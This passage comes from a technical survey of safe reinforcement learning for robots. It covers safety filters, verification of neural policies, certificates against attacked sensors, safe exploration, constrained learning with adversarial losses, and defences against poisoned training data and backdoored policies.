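Even without a disturbance, a filter can stop a robot from finishing its task. Suppose a robot drives straight towards a round pillar that stands directly between it and its goal. The filter removes the part of the motion that leads into the pillar. Since the motion has no sideways part, the robot stops and stays there. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes how filters can create unwanted resting points and endless loops, even if the original controller would always reach the goal.

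To fix this, they tune the controller and the filter together on simulated runs. In obstacle-avoidance examples, this removed resting points that attracted the robot from nearby positions. The method covers only linear systems with linear controllers. With an obstacle in the way, the best possible outcome is usually one unstable resting point, from which a slight nudge frees the robot.

A filter can't always be made less cautious, because it can also fail to account for a danger. October 2026 work on humanoid robots found that safety filters could fail when an attacker chose the robot's goals. The filters described here also assume that the measured state is correct. If a sensor measures the wall as 15 metres away when it is 12, the filter will let the car coast even though the worst disturbance can already make it crash.

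## Certificates for whole trajectories and for attacked sensors

A safety filter can allow for false readings only if its designers know how wrong the readings can be. In many robots, a neural network turns camera images into positions and speeds, so a small change to an image could cause a large error. Researchers first bounded such errors for image classifiers. But a proof about one input to a policy doesn't show that a whole run is safe, because each action changes the later inputs.

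### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts with the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output. Suppose a distance reading has an error x between −1 and 1 centimetres, and a tiny network turns the wheels by

$$y=\max(0,\,x+1)-\max(0,\,x)$$

degrees. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts y between −1 and 2. The true range is only 0 to 1, because both terms depend on the same x.

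Linear bound propagation expresses bounds as functions of x. On this range the first term always equals x + 1, and the second lies between x and (x + 1)/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives (x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ 1, so y is between 0 and 1, which is exact here.

In larger networks the linear bounds are loose too, because many units max(0, z) could have either a negative or a positive z. Branch and bound splits the problem into two cases, one for each sign of a unit's z, and the unit is exactly linear within each case. Every split can double the number of cases, so 20 such units can produce about a million.

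*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verifiers combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It also describes networks trained to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, one such network has 57% accuracy on unaltered images, and the verifier proved that 35% of the images keep their correct label. The best defended model in Bunzel's comparison had 75% accuracy under attack with this budget, but its robustness was not proved. For a wider network with a budget of 2/255, the verifier left 14% of images undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

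Verifiers can also have bugs. In the competition, the winning tool gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the fourth-place tool gave 94 such answers.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs only a network's outputs, so it works for networks that are too large for bound propagation. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and takes the most common answer. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if an answer has probability p under the noise, it remains the most common one for every change whose Euclidean size is below

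$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The certificate applies to the noisy network, and p comes from sampling, so the result holds only with a chosen statistical confidence.

For the corridor robot with 200 range sensors, noise of 2 centimetres and p = 0.99 give a radius of 2 × 2.33 = 4.7 centimetres. This covers a 4-centimetre error in one reading, but not a 1-centimetre error in every reading, which has a Euclidean size of √200 = 14.1 centimetres. To cover the larger error, the noise would have to exceed 6 centimetres, and the robot would still have to choose the same action 99% of the time.

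### How small errors compound

Suppose a certificate proves that false readings can shift the robot's state by at most 0.01 in any one step, through the action they cause. If the dynamics multiply an existing deviation by a factor a at each step, the deviation after T steps is at most

$$0.01\,\big(1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{T-1}\big)=0.01\,\frac{a^T-1}{a-1}$$

With a = 1.1, this is 11.6 after 50 steps, more than a thousand times the single-step error, so a certificate for single steps is worthless. With a = 0.9, it stays below 0.1 forever, and the same certificate is sufficient.

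A system with a factor below 1 is contracting, which means nearby trajectories approach each other. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) trains a controller together with a distance measure under which the controlled system contracts, and uses bound propagation to prove the contraction.

A safe set can also stop errors from compounding. If false readings can change the car's braking by at most 0.5 m/s², an engineer can add that change to the disturbance and compute the safe set for the total. A controller that keeps the car in this set at every step keeps it safe indefinitely, however far it strays from its undisturbed path.

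For a policy with a few discrete actions, a verifier may be able to prove that an attack can't change the action at a given step. If the proof succeeds at every step, the attack has no effect on the run. But if the proof has a 99% chance of succeeding at each step, independently of the other steps, it covers every step in only about 5% of 300-step runs.

### Policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the outcome of a whole episode, so some actions may change under attack. In the video game Pong, for example, a wrong move matters little while the ball is far away. Their method adds Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy sees it. Let p be the probability that a run has some property under this noise alone. Under any attack, the probability is still at least

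$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\Big),\qquad B=\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2}$$

where δ<sub>t</sub> is the attacker's change at step t. B limits the attacker's total over the episode, and the attacker can save it for the most critical steps.

The proof for classifiers doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on the attack only shifting the centre of the noise. An attacker who watches a robot can base later changes on how it responded to earlier noise, so the resulting distribution of runs is no longer just a shifted version of the original.

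The formula comes from the worst case, in which a robot stays safe exactly when the noise in one reading at the first step is below a threshold. Without an attack, this happens with probability p. An attacker who adds B to the reading moves it B/σ standard deviations towards the threshold, and the probability of safety falls to exactly the value in the formula. Kumar and colleagues prove that an attacker can't do better by spreading the budget over time or adapting it. The bound therefore can't be improved without further assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

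The experiments certify reward, but the theorem holds for any yes-or-no property of a run, including "the total cost stays under the limit". If the cost stays under the limit with probability 0.99 under the noise, and B equals σ, then it does so under attack with probability at least Φ(2.33 − 1) ≈ 0.91.

Attacks on policies usually have a budget for each step, so the total budget B grows with the number of steps. With a Euclidean budget of 0.05 per step over 300 steps, B is 0.05 × √300 = 0.87. If σ is 0.2, the guarantee falls to Φ(2.33 − 4.33) ≈ 0.02. It stays above 0.9 only for trajectories of up to 17 steps. If the budget limits each of 200 readings separately, B is 14 times larger and the guarantee is practically zero.

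More testing helps only a little. If all of 10,000 noisy runs stay under the limit, p is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence, but the guarantee over 300 steps is only about 0.18. More noise would help if the robot could tolerate it. Guaranteeing 0.9 over 300 steps with p = 0.99 would require σ = 0.83.

An average-cost limit is even more fragile. Suppose 1% of noisy runs have a cost of 300 and the rest have a cost of 0, so the mean is 3, below a limit of 5. With B = σ, the theorem does not rule out an attack that raises the share of high-cost runs to 9.2% and the mean cost to about 28.

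Kumar and colleagues tested short tasks, including a single round of Pong and 250 steps of the game Freeway. In Pong and in a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average reward of the smoothed policies was higher than what undefended policies earned under an actual attack. For full games of Pong, they found that the certificates don't scale with game length. The smoothed policies also withstood attacks much better than guaranteed, but it is unclear whether the bound was too loose for these tasks or the attacks were weak.

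### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis follows a set of states instead of a single one. A verifier starts with all permitted initial states, bounds the policy's actions over that set, and computes a set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats the process from the new set for a chosen number of steps. If none of the resulting sets contains a failure state, the policy is safe for that many steps.

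These sets can grow even when the true deviations don't. Many tools enclose the states in a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the motion turns a square box by 45 degrees, the new box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. After 20 such steps the box is about 1,000 times as wide, although the true set has only rotated.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this growth by joining all steps of the policy and the dynamics into one graph. Linear bounds can then express a later state directly in terms of the starting state, which preserves the connections between steps. Where the bounds are too loose, their tool, CLIPPER, splits the set of states at the starting step or a later one and checks each part separately.

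CLIPPER certified six of 12 standard problems from a 2025 competition. Four of the others have requirements that the controller doesn't meet, and no tool in the comparison certified the remaining two. The proofs apply to a version of each system that moves in discrete time steps, so they don't cover what happens between steps.

A designer can also train the policy to make certification easier. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, start with a policy from ordinary safe reinforcement learning and extend the certified horizon one step at a time:

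1. A verifier bounds the states that the policy can reach after k steps.
2. If the bounds overlap with failure states, training continues with a penalty on the overlap.
3. The algorithm stores regions that came close to failure and keeps training on them, so that longer horizons don't undo the safety of earlier steps.
4. If one policy can't be certified for every starting state, the algorithm trains further policies for the remaining regions. The robot picks one according to where it starts.

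Andam and colleagues also use bounds on a policy's output as a training penalty, but their bounds apply to one observation at a time. The table shows the horizons that Wu and colleagues certified and some of the results for CLIPPER.

| Source | System | State variables | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Lane following | 3 | 80 | Certified |
| | Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | Certified |
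| | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 50 | Certified |
| | Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | Certified |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Cruise control | 6 | 50 | Certified in 0.5 seconds |
| | Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Certified in 3.5 seconds |
| | Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not certified by any tool |
| | Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 50 | Not certified by any tool |

The docking problem has only four state variables, so size isn't the only obstacle.

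Five standard safe reinforcement learning methods did much worse on verification in Wu and colleagues' tests. In lane following, the verifier could certify them for at most 8 steps from every starting state, even though over 99.9% of sampled runs were safe for 500 steps. Certification reduced reward in this task, where the certified policy earned 214 and the best of the other methods earned 383. In the other four tasks, the certified policies earned about as much as the rest.

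The guarantee ends with the last certified step, which for the three-dimensional drone is step 15 of a 500-step episode. No violation occurred in full-episode tests from 10 million sampled starting states. This puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence, but only for starting states sampled the same way. The proofs also assume that a neural network describes the dynamics exactly, with no disturbance, so they don't apply to a real drone that behaves differently from the network's predictions.

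### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Some certificates have no time limit. A Lyapunov function W is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease at every step:

$$W\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big)<W(x)\quad\text{for every }x\neq 0\text{ with }W(x)\le c$$

Here the target is at x = 0 and f gives the next state. A system that starts where W is below c always stays in that region, because leaving it would require W to increase. Under some further technical conditions, the system also approaches the target. The barrier functions used in safety filters have a weaker requirement, since the system only has to stay within its limits.

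Both conditions concern a single step, so the verifier doesn't have to track bounds over a long horizon. But it has to check every state in the region, whereas a classifier's certificate covers only a small ball around one image. Training enforces the conditions at sampled states, and a verifier then searches for violations between them. Many methods add any violations found to the training data and repeat. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains the controller and the Lyapunov function together, then verifies them over continuous regions.

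The systems are still small. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of competition problems with barrier-type certificates for nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables. Another set concerns Lyapunov functions for a drone in a vertical plane, with a small network in place of its equations of motion. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) includes a bounded disturbance and covers six systems, but reports that the computation needed for verification grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

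A network built from max(0, z) units divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is linear in each. *Hyperlyve* (2026) lists these regions in parallel, more than 150 times faster than competing tools, and checks the Lyapunov condition in each one. The paper also proves that the general problem is co-NP-complete, which, like NP-hardness, makes it very unlikely that any method is fast in every case. Faster tools can therefore check more systems, but some networks will probably still take too long to check.

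### Braking with imperfect sensors

In the earlier braking example, a car at 10 m/s needs 12.5 metres to stop under the worst disturbance. Suppose its sensors can be wrong by 0.5 metres in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed. When they show 10 m/s, the car may be travelling at 10.5 m/s, and the wall may be half a metre closer than measured. The measured gap must therefore be at least

$$\frac{10.5^2}{8}+0.5\approx 14.3\text{ metres}$$

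The speed error accounts for 1.3 of the extra 1.8 metres, and this part grows with speed. At 20 m/s, the required gap rises from 50 to 53 metres, and the speed error accounts for 2.5 of the extra 3.

The filter also has to intervene earlier. With exact measurements, it let the car coast for a tenth of a second at 15 metres and 10 m/s. With these sensor errors, the car could really be at 14.5 metres and 10.5 m/s, where coasting could lower the safety value from 0.7 to −0.6, so the filter has to brake at once.

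### Measurement-robust barrier functions

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build such an allowance into a barrier filter. If x̂ is the estimated state and its error is at most ε, the control action u must satisfy

$$\dot h(\hat x,u)-\epsilon\,\big(L_1+L_2\lVert u\rVert\big)\;\ge\;-\alpha\big(h(\hat x)\big)$$

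Here ḣ is the rate at which the barrier function h would change if the estimate were correct. The increasing function α limits how quickly h may fall, and L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> measure how strongly the terms of the condition depend on the state. The allowance grows with the size of the action because a large action based on a wrong estimate can do more harm than a small one. When ε = 0, the condition reduces to the ordinary barrier condition.

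Dean and colleagues also derive how much error a filter can tolerate in each state. The tolerance is high where the controls strongly affect h, or where the system would stay safe without control. Their definition doesn't limit the strength of u, so a car with limited brakes needs a further check that the required action is possible.

In a simulation, a Segway had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within a safe set while its pitch measurement was off by a constant 0.2. An ordinary barrier filter let it leave the set, but the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. The results were the same when a model trained on 800 images estimated the position and pitch from a camera. The largest estimation error in that run was 0.201, and the filter allowed for only 0.2, so the theorem didn't strictly cover the run. Dean and colleagues also estimated L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> from differences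 between grid points, which could miss steeper changes in between.

### GUARDIAN

Dean and colleagues' filter needs an error bound but doesn't calculate how far an attacker could shift the estimate. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, compute this while the system is running. At every step, their filter does the following:

1. It takes the received observation and considers every observation within the attacker's budget of it. The true one must be among them.
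2. A network verifier bounds the state estimates that these observations could produce.
3. The filter widens the bounds by the estimator's ordinary error, which gives a box that contains the true state.
4. It applies the rule of a least-restrictive filter, but judges each action by the worst state in the box.

Even if the box contains states from which a crash is unavoidable, the real system may still be safe. In the braking example, full braking is the best action for every state in the box, so if the true state is in the safe set, full braking keeps it there.

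The proof requires that one direction of control is safe for all the dangerous states in the box. This can fail in a narrow corridor if the estimate is so uncertain that the robot may be about to touch either wall, because steering left helps in one case and causes a collision in the other. The theorem therefore assumes that the attack and the estimation error are small enough, which the filter has to check at every step. It also assumes a single control input, such as a steering angle.

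Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on a simulated aircraft that taxies along a runway and estimates its position from 8 × 16 pixel images. An attack with a budget of 0.021 per pixel steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the aircraft stayed on with the filter. Each step took about 0.03 seconds, within the 0.1 seconds between control actions. They also simulated 100,000 trajectories consistent with the received images, and all stayed on the runway. The disturbances in these simulations were random, so this was a weaker test than the worst case in the theorem.

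Another test used a vehicle that measured its distance from four landmarks. With the landmarks in a triangular arrangement, the same attack caused larger position errors in some areas than in others. In those areas, the verifier's boxes were wider and the filter kept the vehicle further from the boundary. All 20 sample runs stayed safe, while a filter that treated the estimate as correct allowed violations.

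On a simple system with one state variable, the measurement-robust barrier filter was safe but more cautious than GUARDIAN at an attack budget of 0.1. At 0.2, the filter could no longer find a permitted action, while GUARDIAN still kept the system safe. GUARDIAN's main limitation is that it computes its safety value on a grid, and the tests had at most four state variables.

### Where the error bound comes from

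A verifier can prove a limit on how far an estimate moves when an attacker changes an image by up to a fixed amount, but it can't prove that the estimate was correct for the original image, because no formula describes what a camera shows from each position. Rober and colleagues assume a bound on the error for unaltered images and suggest determining that bound by calibration after training.

Calibration gives a weaker guarantee than the theorem needs. As with clean test episodes, finding no error above 0.5 metres in 3,000 independent images does not rule out a 0.1% rate of larger errors. At that rate, if errors at different steps were independent, a run of 300 steps would have about a 26% chance of including at least one. But real errors tend to cluster, for example when the sun is low, and the test images may not include those conditions.

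Dean and colleagues relate the error to the density of the training data. In their simplified model, the error in a state is at most

$$Lr+\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where n is the number of training examples within distance r of that state, s reflects the noise in their labels, and L reflects how quickly the quantity being learned changes. With L = 1, r = 0.05 and s = 0.1, four nearby examples give a bound of 0.1, and a hundred give 0.06. Going below 0.05 requires a smaller r, but with three state variables, halving r leaves only about an eighth of the examples within range. Dean and colleagues note that machine learning research usually studies average errors, and they regard bounds for individual inputs as an area for future work.

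Robustness to physical changes is harder to certify than robustness to small pixel changes. Ladner and colleagues describe one set of competition problems where the task is to determine whether a classifier's output stays the same when the camera moves slightly. The permitted movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another approach replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates images. Ladner and colleagues describe a version of the taxiing problem in which this network produces the runway image from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then analyse the whole chain from the aircraft's state to its steering. The proof covers every image the generator can produce within the specified ranges, but it doesn't cover a runway with fresh paint or an unfamiliar shadow if the generator never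 produces such an image.

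## Adversaries and accidents during training

Certificates and safety filters protect a robot once its designers have a finished policy or a good model of its motion. A robot that learns by trial and error can do harm before either exists. In the earlier Lagrangian example, the corridor robot drove fast for four batches, at six times the permitted cost, before it slowed down. Safe exploration means keeping to the limit from the first episode of learning.

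### Exploring from a known safe policy

Suppose the corridor robot always starts to brake 0.6 metres before a wall, and its designers know only that the friction coefficient lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The robot may drive at 1.5 metres per second, because at that speed it stops in time on any floor in that range. Each stop also measures the friction. Once the data narrow the range to 0.4–0.6, the robot may drive at 2.1 metres per second, and at 0.48–0.52 it may drive at 2.3. If the true value is 0.5, the real limit is about 2.4. The robot gets close to this limit while always driving slowly enough to stop in time on any floor that is still plausible.

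*ActSafe* (2024) applies this idea to whole policies. It starts with policies that are safe under the designers' prior knowledge and adds others as the data rule out models in which they would be unsafe. The best policy may lie outside the initial set, so the robot has to explore both to enlarge the set and to find reward.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed a successor called SBSRL. The robot doesn't know its dynamics f, but a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a standard deviation to each prediction, gives a set F<sub>n</sub> of plausible dynamics before episode n. Safety then requires

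$$\max_{f\in F_n} V_c(\pi,f)\le\kappa$$

Finding this maximum is usually intractable, so SBSRL checks a finite number of sampled models instead:

1. The designers supply a rough model and a bound B on its error. At least one policy must meet the cost limit with some margin under every model within that bound.
2. The algorithm draws M complete models at random. Wherever a model's prediction falls outside the current error margin, the algorithm moves it to the edge of the margin.
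3. It considers only policies that meet a slightly stricter cost limit in all M models. Of these, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward, provided that the policy passes through enough uncertain states to be informative.
4. The robot runs this policy for one episode, and the new data narrow the margin.
5. When no safe policy would be informative enough, exploration stops and the robot keeps the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

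Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the robot runs meets the expected-cost limit, and exploration ends after finitely many episodes with a nearly optimal policy. That policy is nearly optimal only among those the robot can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. For example, an aircraft too close to a tower to turn back can pass it on the left or the right, but every path in between hits the tower. If the aircraft starts with a safe route on the left, it may never learn that the route on the right is faster.

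The proof requires one sampled model to be close to the true dynamics everywhere, which can take an enormous number of samples. With B = 2 and 95% confidence, the formula gives a minimum of about 9,000 samples for four state variables and about 80 billion for twelve. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer were enough in practice.

In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible return. A version that checked only the average model violated the limit in both tasks. SBSRL also found a good pendulum policy faster than two versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five episodes.

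The team then tested SBSRL on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. Starting from a policy learned from recorded drives, SBSRL increased the reward and kept the cost within the limit throughout, while a version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs. The test used three training seeds. It replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Even where the theorem applies, it limits only the expected cost of an episode, so a single episode can still end in a crash.

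### Uncertainty that shrinks and budgets that do not

The worst case over F<sub>n</sub> has the same form as the cost limit in a robust constrained MDP. The designer of a robust constrained MDP fixes the uncertainty set in advance, whereas F<sub>n</sub> shrinks as the robot learns, so caution reduces the robot's performance less over time.

Collecting more data doesn't shrink an attacker's budget. In the earlier braking example, oil can still lower the friction coefficient to 0.1, and a robot that has learned to drive at 2.3 metres per second then needs 2.7 metres to stop but has only 0.6. RHC-UCRL, described earlier, narrows its error margin for the dynamics as it collects data, but still allows the opponent its full range of actions.

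### Regret and violation when losses change

In an adversarial MDP, the transition function stays fixed but the losses can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. A delivery robot might face new prices for each route every morning, set by someone who knows its learning algorithm. The usual performance measure is again regret, but the comparison is now with the best policy that meets the cost limit:

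$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\ell_t(\pi_t)-\ell_t(\pi^*)\big)$$

Here ℓ<sub>t</sub>(π) is the expected loss of policy π in episode t, and π* is the feasible policy with the lowest total loss in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode approaches that of π* or falls below it.

There are two ways to add up violations:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_c(\pi_t)-\kappa\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\,V_c(\pi_t)-\kappa\big)$$

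In the left sum, safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. The Lagrangian example settled into a cycle of one fast batch with a cost of 6 and ten steady batches with a cost of 0.5 each. With κ = 1, the left sum over each cycle is 5 − 10 × 0.5 = 0, so the robot appears to have no violations. The right sum, called positive or hard violation, rises by 5 every cycle. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, reject cancellation because avoiding one collision does not "repair" an earlier crash.

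Even hard violation is calculated from each policy's expected cost, so rare runs with many collisions can still go uncounted, as with robot A earlier. In this literature, "hard" means that the limit applies to the policy used in every episode, not to every run or step.

### Why no learner can guarantee both

Low regret and low violation are not always compatible. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved this in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, using a game in which each side has two actions. In terms of the corridor example, the robot drives fast or carefully each day, and an opponent makes the floor dry or wet. The robot's long-run average penalty must not exceed zero.

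| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | Reward 1, penalty −1 | Reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Drive carefully | Reward 0, penalty −1 | Reward −1, penalty −1 |

If at most half the days are wet, a robot that knew this in advance would always drive fast. It would earn 1 per day, and its average penalty would be zero or less.

The opponent starts with wet days and continues until the robot has driven fast on no more than three quarters of all days so far. This must happen eventually, because if the floor stayed wet forever, the robot could meet the limit only by driving fast on at most half of the days. The opponent then keeps the floor dry for an equal number of days and starts again.

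Suppose the first wet period lasts 500 days, and the robot drives fast on 375 of them and carefully on 125. It earns 250. Even if it drives fast on all 500 dry days that follow, its total is 750. Half of the 1,000 days were wet, so driving fast every day would have met the limit and earned 1,000. The robot slowed down because it couldn't predict whether the wet days would end. If they had continued, driving fast every day would have broken the limit. At the end of every such cycle, the robot has driven fast on at most seven eighths of all days, so its regret is at least an eighth of the number of days.

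Mannor and colleagues also determined how much reward a learner can guarantee. In this game it is 1 − q per day, where q is the share of wet days. If half the days are wet, the learner can guarantee 0.5 instead of 1, and no strategy can guarantee more.

The difficulty arises because the opponent influences the penalty. In another example, the opponent changes only the reward, and the learner can then match the best feasible choice in hindsight.

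### Weaker goals for changing costs

*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proves that both regret and hard violation can grow as slowly as √T even when costs change arbitrarily. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the paper uses an easier comparison, measuring the learner only against policies that are safe in every episode. In the wet-floor game, such a policy may drive fast with a probability of at most one half. It earns 0.5 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, so with half the days wet the benchmark falls from 1 to 0.25. The algorithm also needs to see the cost of every action after each episode, including those the robot didn't take.

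Other methods compare the learner's reward with a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the optimal reward, where ρ is the margin by which some policy meets the constraints in every round. With ρ = 0.1, this fraction is only about 9%.

*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) studies bandits, which have actions but no states. It keeps the full benchmark but lets the guarantee weaken as the costs become less stable. C is the distance between the average costs in each round and a fixed reference, summed over all T rounds. If the learner sees the losses and costs of every action, the bounds on regret and hard violation both grow like √T + C, apart from logarithmic factors. If it sees only those of the action it took, the regret bound becomes √T + C√T. With T = 10,000 and C = 100, the first expression is 200 and the second is 10,100, which is uninformative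 when losses lie between 0 and 1 because regret then can't exceed 10,000.

### Rates for random costs with a fixed distribution

The prospects are much better if losses change arbitrarily but costs are random draws from one fixed distribution. What the learner can guarantee then depends on what it knows at the start:

| Prior knowledge | Hard violation over T episodes |
|---|---|
| Some policy meets the limit | Grows like √T |
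| Some policy meets the limit with a margin | Stays below a constant |
| One such policy, and its costs | Zero with high probability |

In all three cases, regret grows like √T. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues cite a proof that zero violation with low regret is impossible without further assumptions, even in simple bandits. They think it is realistic to assume the learner knows a safe policy, because many systems have a "do nothing" option. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the last two guarantees to robots with several competing objectives, and shows that zero violation is still possible if the learner knows a safe policy but not its exact costs.

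The zero-violation algorithms mix the known policy with a new one. Suppose κ is 1, the known policy costs 0.8, and the data show only that the new policy costs at most 6. Before each episode, the robot picks the known policy with probability

$$\lambda=\frac{6-1}{6-0.8}\approx 0.96$$

and otherwise tries the new one. The expected cost is then at most 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 6 ≈ 1. As the data lower the upper estimate of 6, the robot can use the new policy more often.

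A known policy with a small margin d makes this slow, because the robot can rarely try anything else. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, reduced the problem by first searching for a safer starting policy. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, finds one whose margin is at least half of ρ, the largest margin that any policy can have, and meets the limit throughout the search. Apart from logarithmic factors and the size of the problem, the regret is

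$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho}$$

The earlier bound was √T/d². For a million episodes with d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the expression falls from 10 million to 11,000.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with zero violation can improve on this dependence on T, d and ρ. When the robot doesn't yet know which of two actions is dangerous, it can try them in only about a d/ρ fraction of its episodes. Each trial yields a small amount of information, proportional to ρ², so telling the two actions apart takes about 1/(dρ) episodes.

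The size of the problem matters in practice. For a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the full formula gives a bound that drops below the largest possible regret only after roughly 40 billion episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) treats problems with linear structure. It also has a version for hard violation, in which the multiplier accumulates only positive estimated violations.

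### Poisoned data and backdoors

An attacker who tampers with a robot's training can do lasting harm without access to the finished robot. Demontis and colleagues list several goals for such attackers, including making an agent learn a policy the attacker chose and hiding a backdoor in the agent.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can change each reward by a limited amount. It proves that the attacker can't make the agent learn the policy the attacker wants if this limit is below a certain threshold, and that the attack is possible above a second, higher threshold. In that case, an attacker who adapts to the agent's learning can succeed in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, while one who ignores it may need exponentially many. The paper's safety certificate guarantees only that the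 attack fails, so the learned policy could still exceed a cost limit.

If the robot learns from recorded runs, the budget is the number of records an attacker can alter. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures the budget in runs if the attacker interferes during data collection, because the interference can affect everything that happens later in a run, and in steps if the attacker edits the records afterwards, because those edits can change single steps. With 300 steps per run, a budget of 10 runs covers up to 3,000 altered steps, so a certificate for 10 altered steps would not protect against it.

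A backdoored policy behaves normally until a trigger appears. In safe reinforcement learning, *PNAct* (2025) defines such a policy as one that meets its constraints in episodes without the trigger and violates them in episodes with it. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) describes triggers that appear in a single step, such as a 3 × 3 pixel patch, or extend over several steps, such as a particular sequence of actions. In a multi-agent setting, another agent can supply the trigger through its behaviour.

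Ordinary safety tests can't rule out a backdoor, because the attacker chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to include. BehaviorGuard and *PolicyGuard* (2026) therefore defend the agent while it operates, with PolicyGuard doing so at each step. A safety filter could also help, since it checks an action regardless of why the policy chose it, but the filter's own model must not be built from the poisoned data.

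### What the proofs need from the cost signal

The zero-violation proofs assume that cost reports have not been tampered with. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues estimate each cost by its observed average and bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality requires independent observations with the correct mean. Zuo and Stradi also assume independent draws from a fixed distribution, and Li, Shu and colleagues assume that each observed cost is correct on average.

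Suppose fast driving has a true cost of 0.02 per step, or 2 per run of 100 steps, with a limit of 1 per run. A faulty bumper switch misses 80% of contacts, so the reported cost is 0.004 per step. After 10,000 steps, the upper end of a 95% Hoeffding interval is 0.0176 per step, or 1.76 per run, so the robot keeps driving cautiously. After 100,000 steps, the upper end is 0.83 per run, which is below the limit, so the robot drives fast all the time. Its true cost is then twice the limit, but the algorithm records no violation.

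Hoeffding's inequality still holds in this example, but only for the reported cost. The proof fails at the next step, where it treats the upper end of the interval as an upper bound on the true cost. More data make the error worse, because the interval shrinks around the wrong value.

The proof can be repaired if the falsification has a known limit. If false reports change N observations by at most C in total, they shift the average by at most C/N, and the algorithm can widen its interval by that amount. *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) adds a similar allowance to the error margin of a Gaussian process. If C stays fixed, the allowance shrinks toward zero as data accumulate. If the switch keeps missing the same share of contacts, C grows in proportion to N, and the allowance stays at 0.016 per step however much data the robot collects. The upper limit after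 100,000 steps is then 2.43 per run, so the robot correctly continues to treat fast driving as unsafe.

*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) and Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues use "corruption" differently, to mean that the real costs change over time while the learner still receives true reports of them. Their bounds limit the violation measured by the costs the learner observes. If the reports are false, the true violation can be higher by up to the total amount of falsification.

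SBSRL assumes a known cost function, so a faulty bumper switch would not affect it, but it depends on uncorrupted measurements of the state. One false cost report between 0 and 1 can shift an average of N reports by at most 1/N, whereas a false position can be arbitrarily far off. *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (2025) proves that one large enough outlier can move a Gaussian process's mean arbitrarily far from the truth. In SBSRL, such an outlier could shift the error margin so far that the algorithm alters the one sampled model that was close to the real dynamics. The paper replaces the limit on total corruption with a limit on the number of false observations, which can each be any size.

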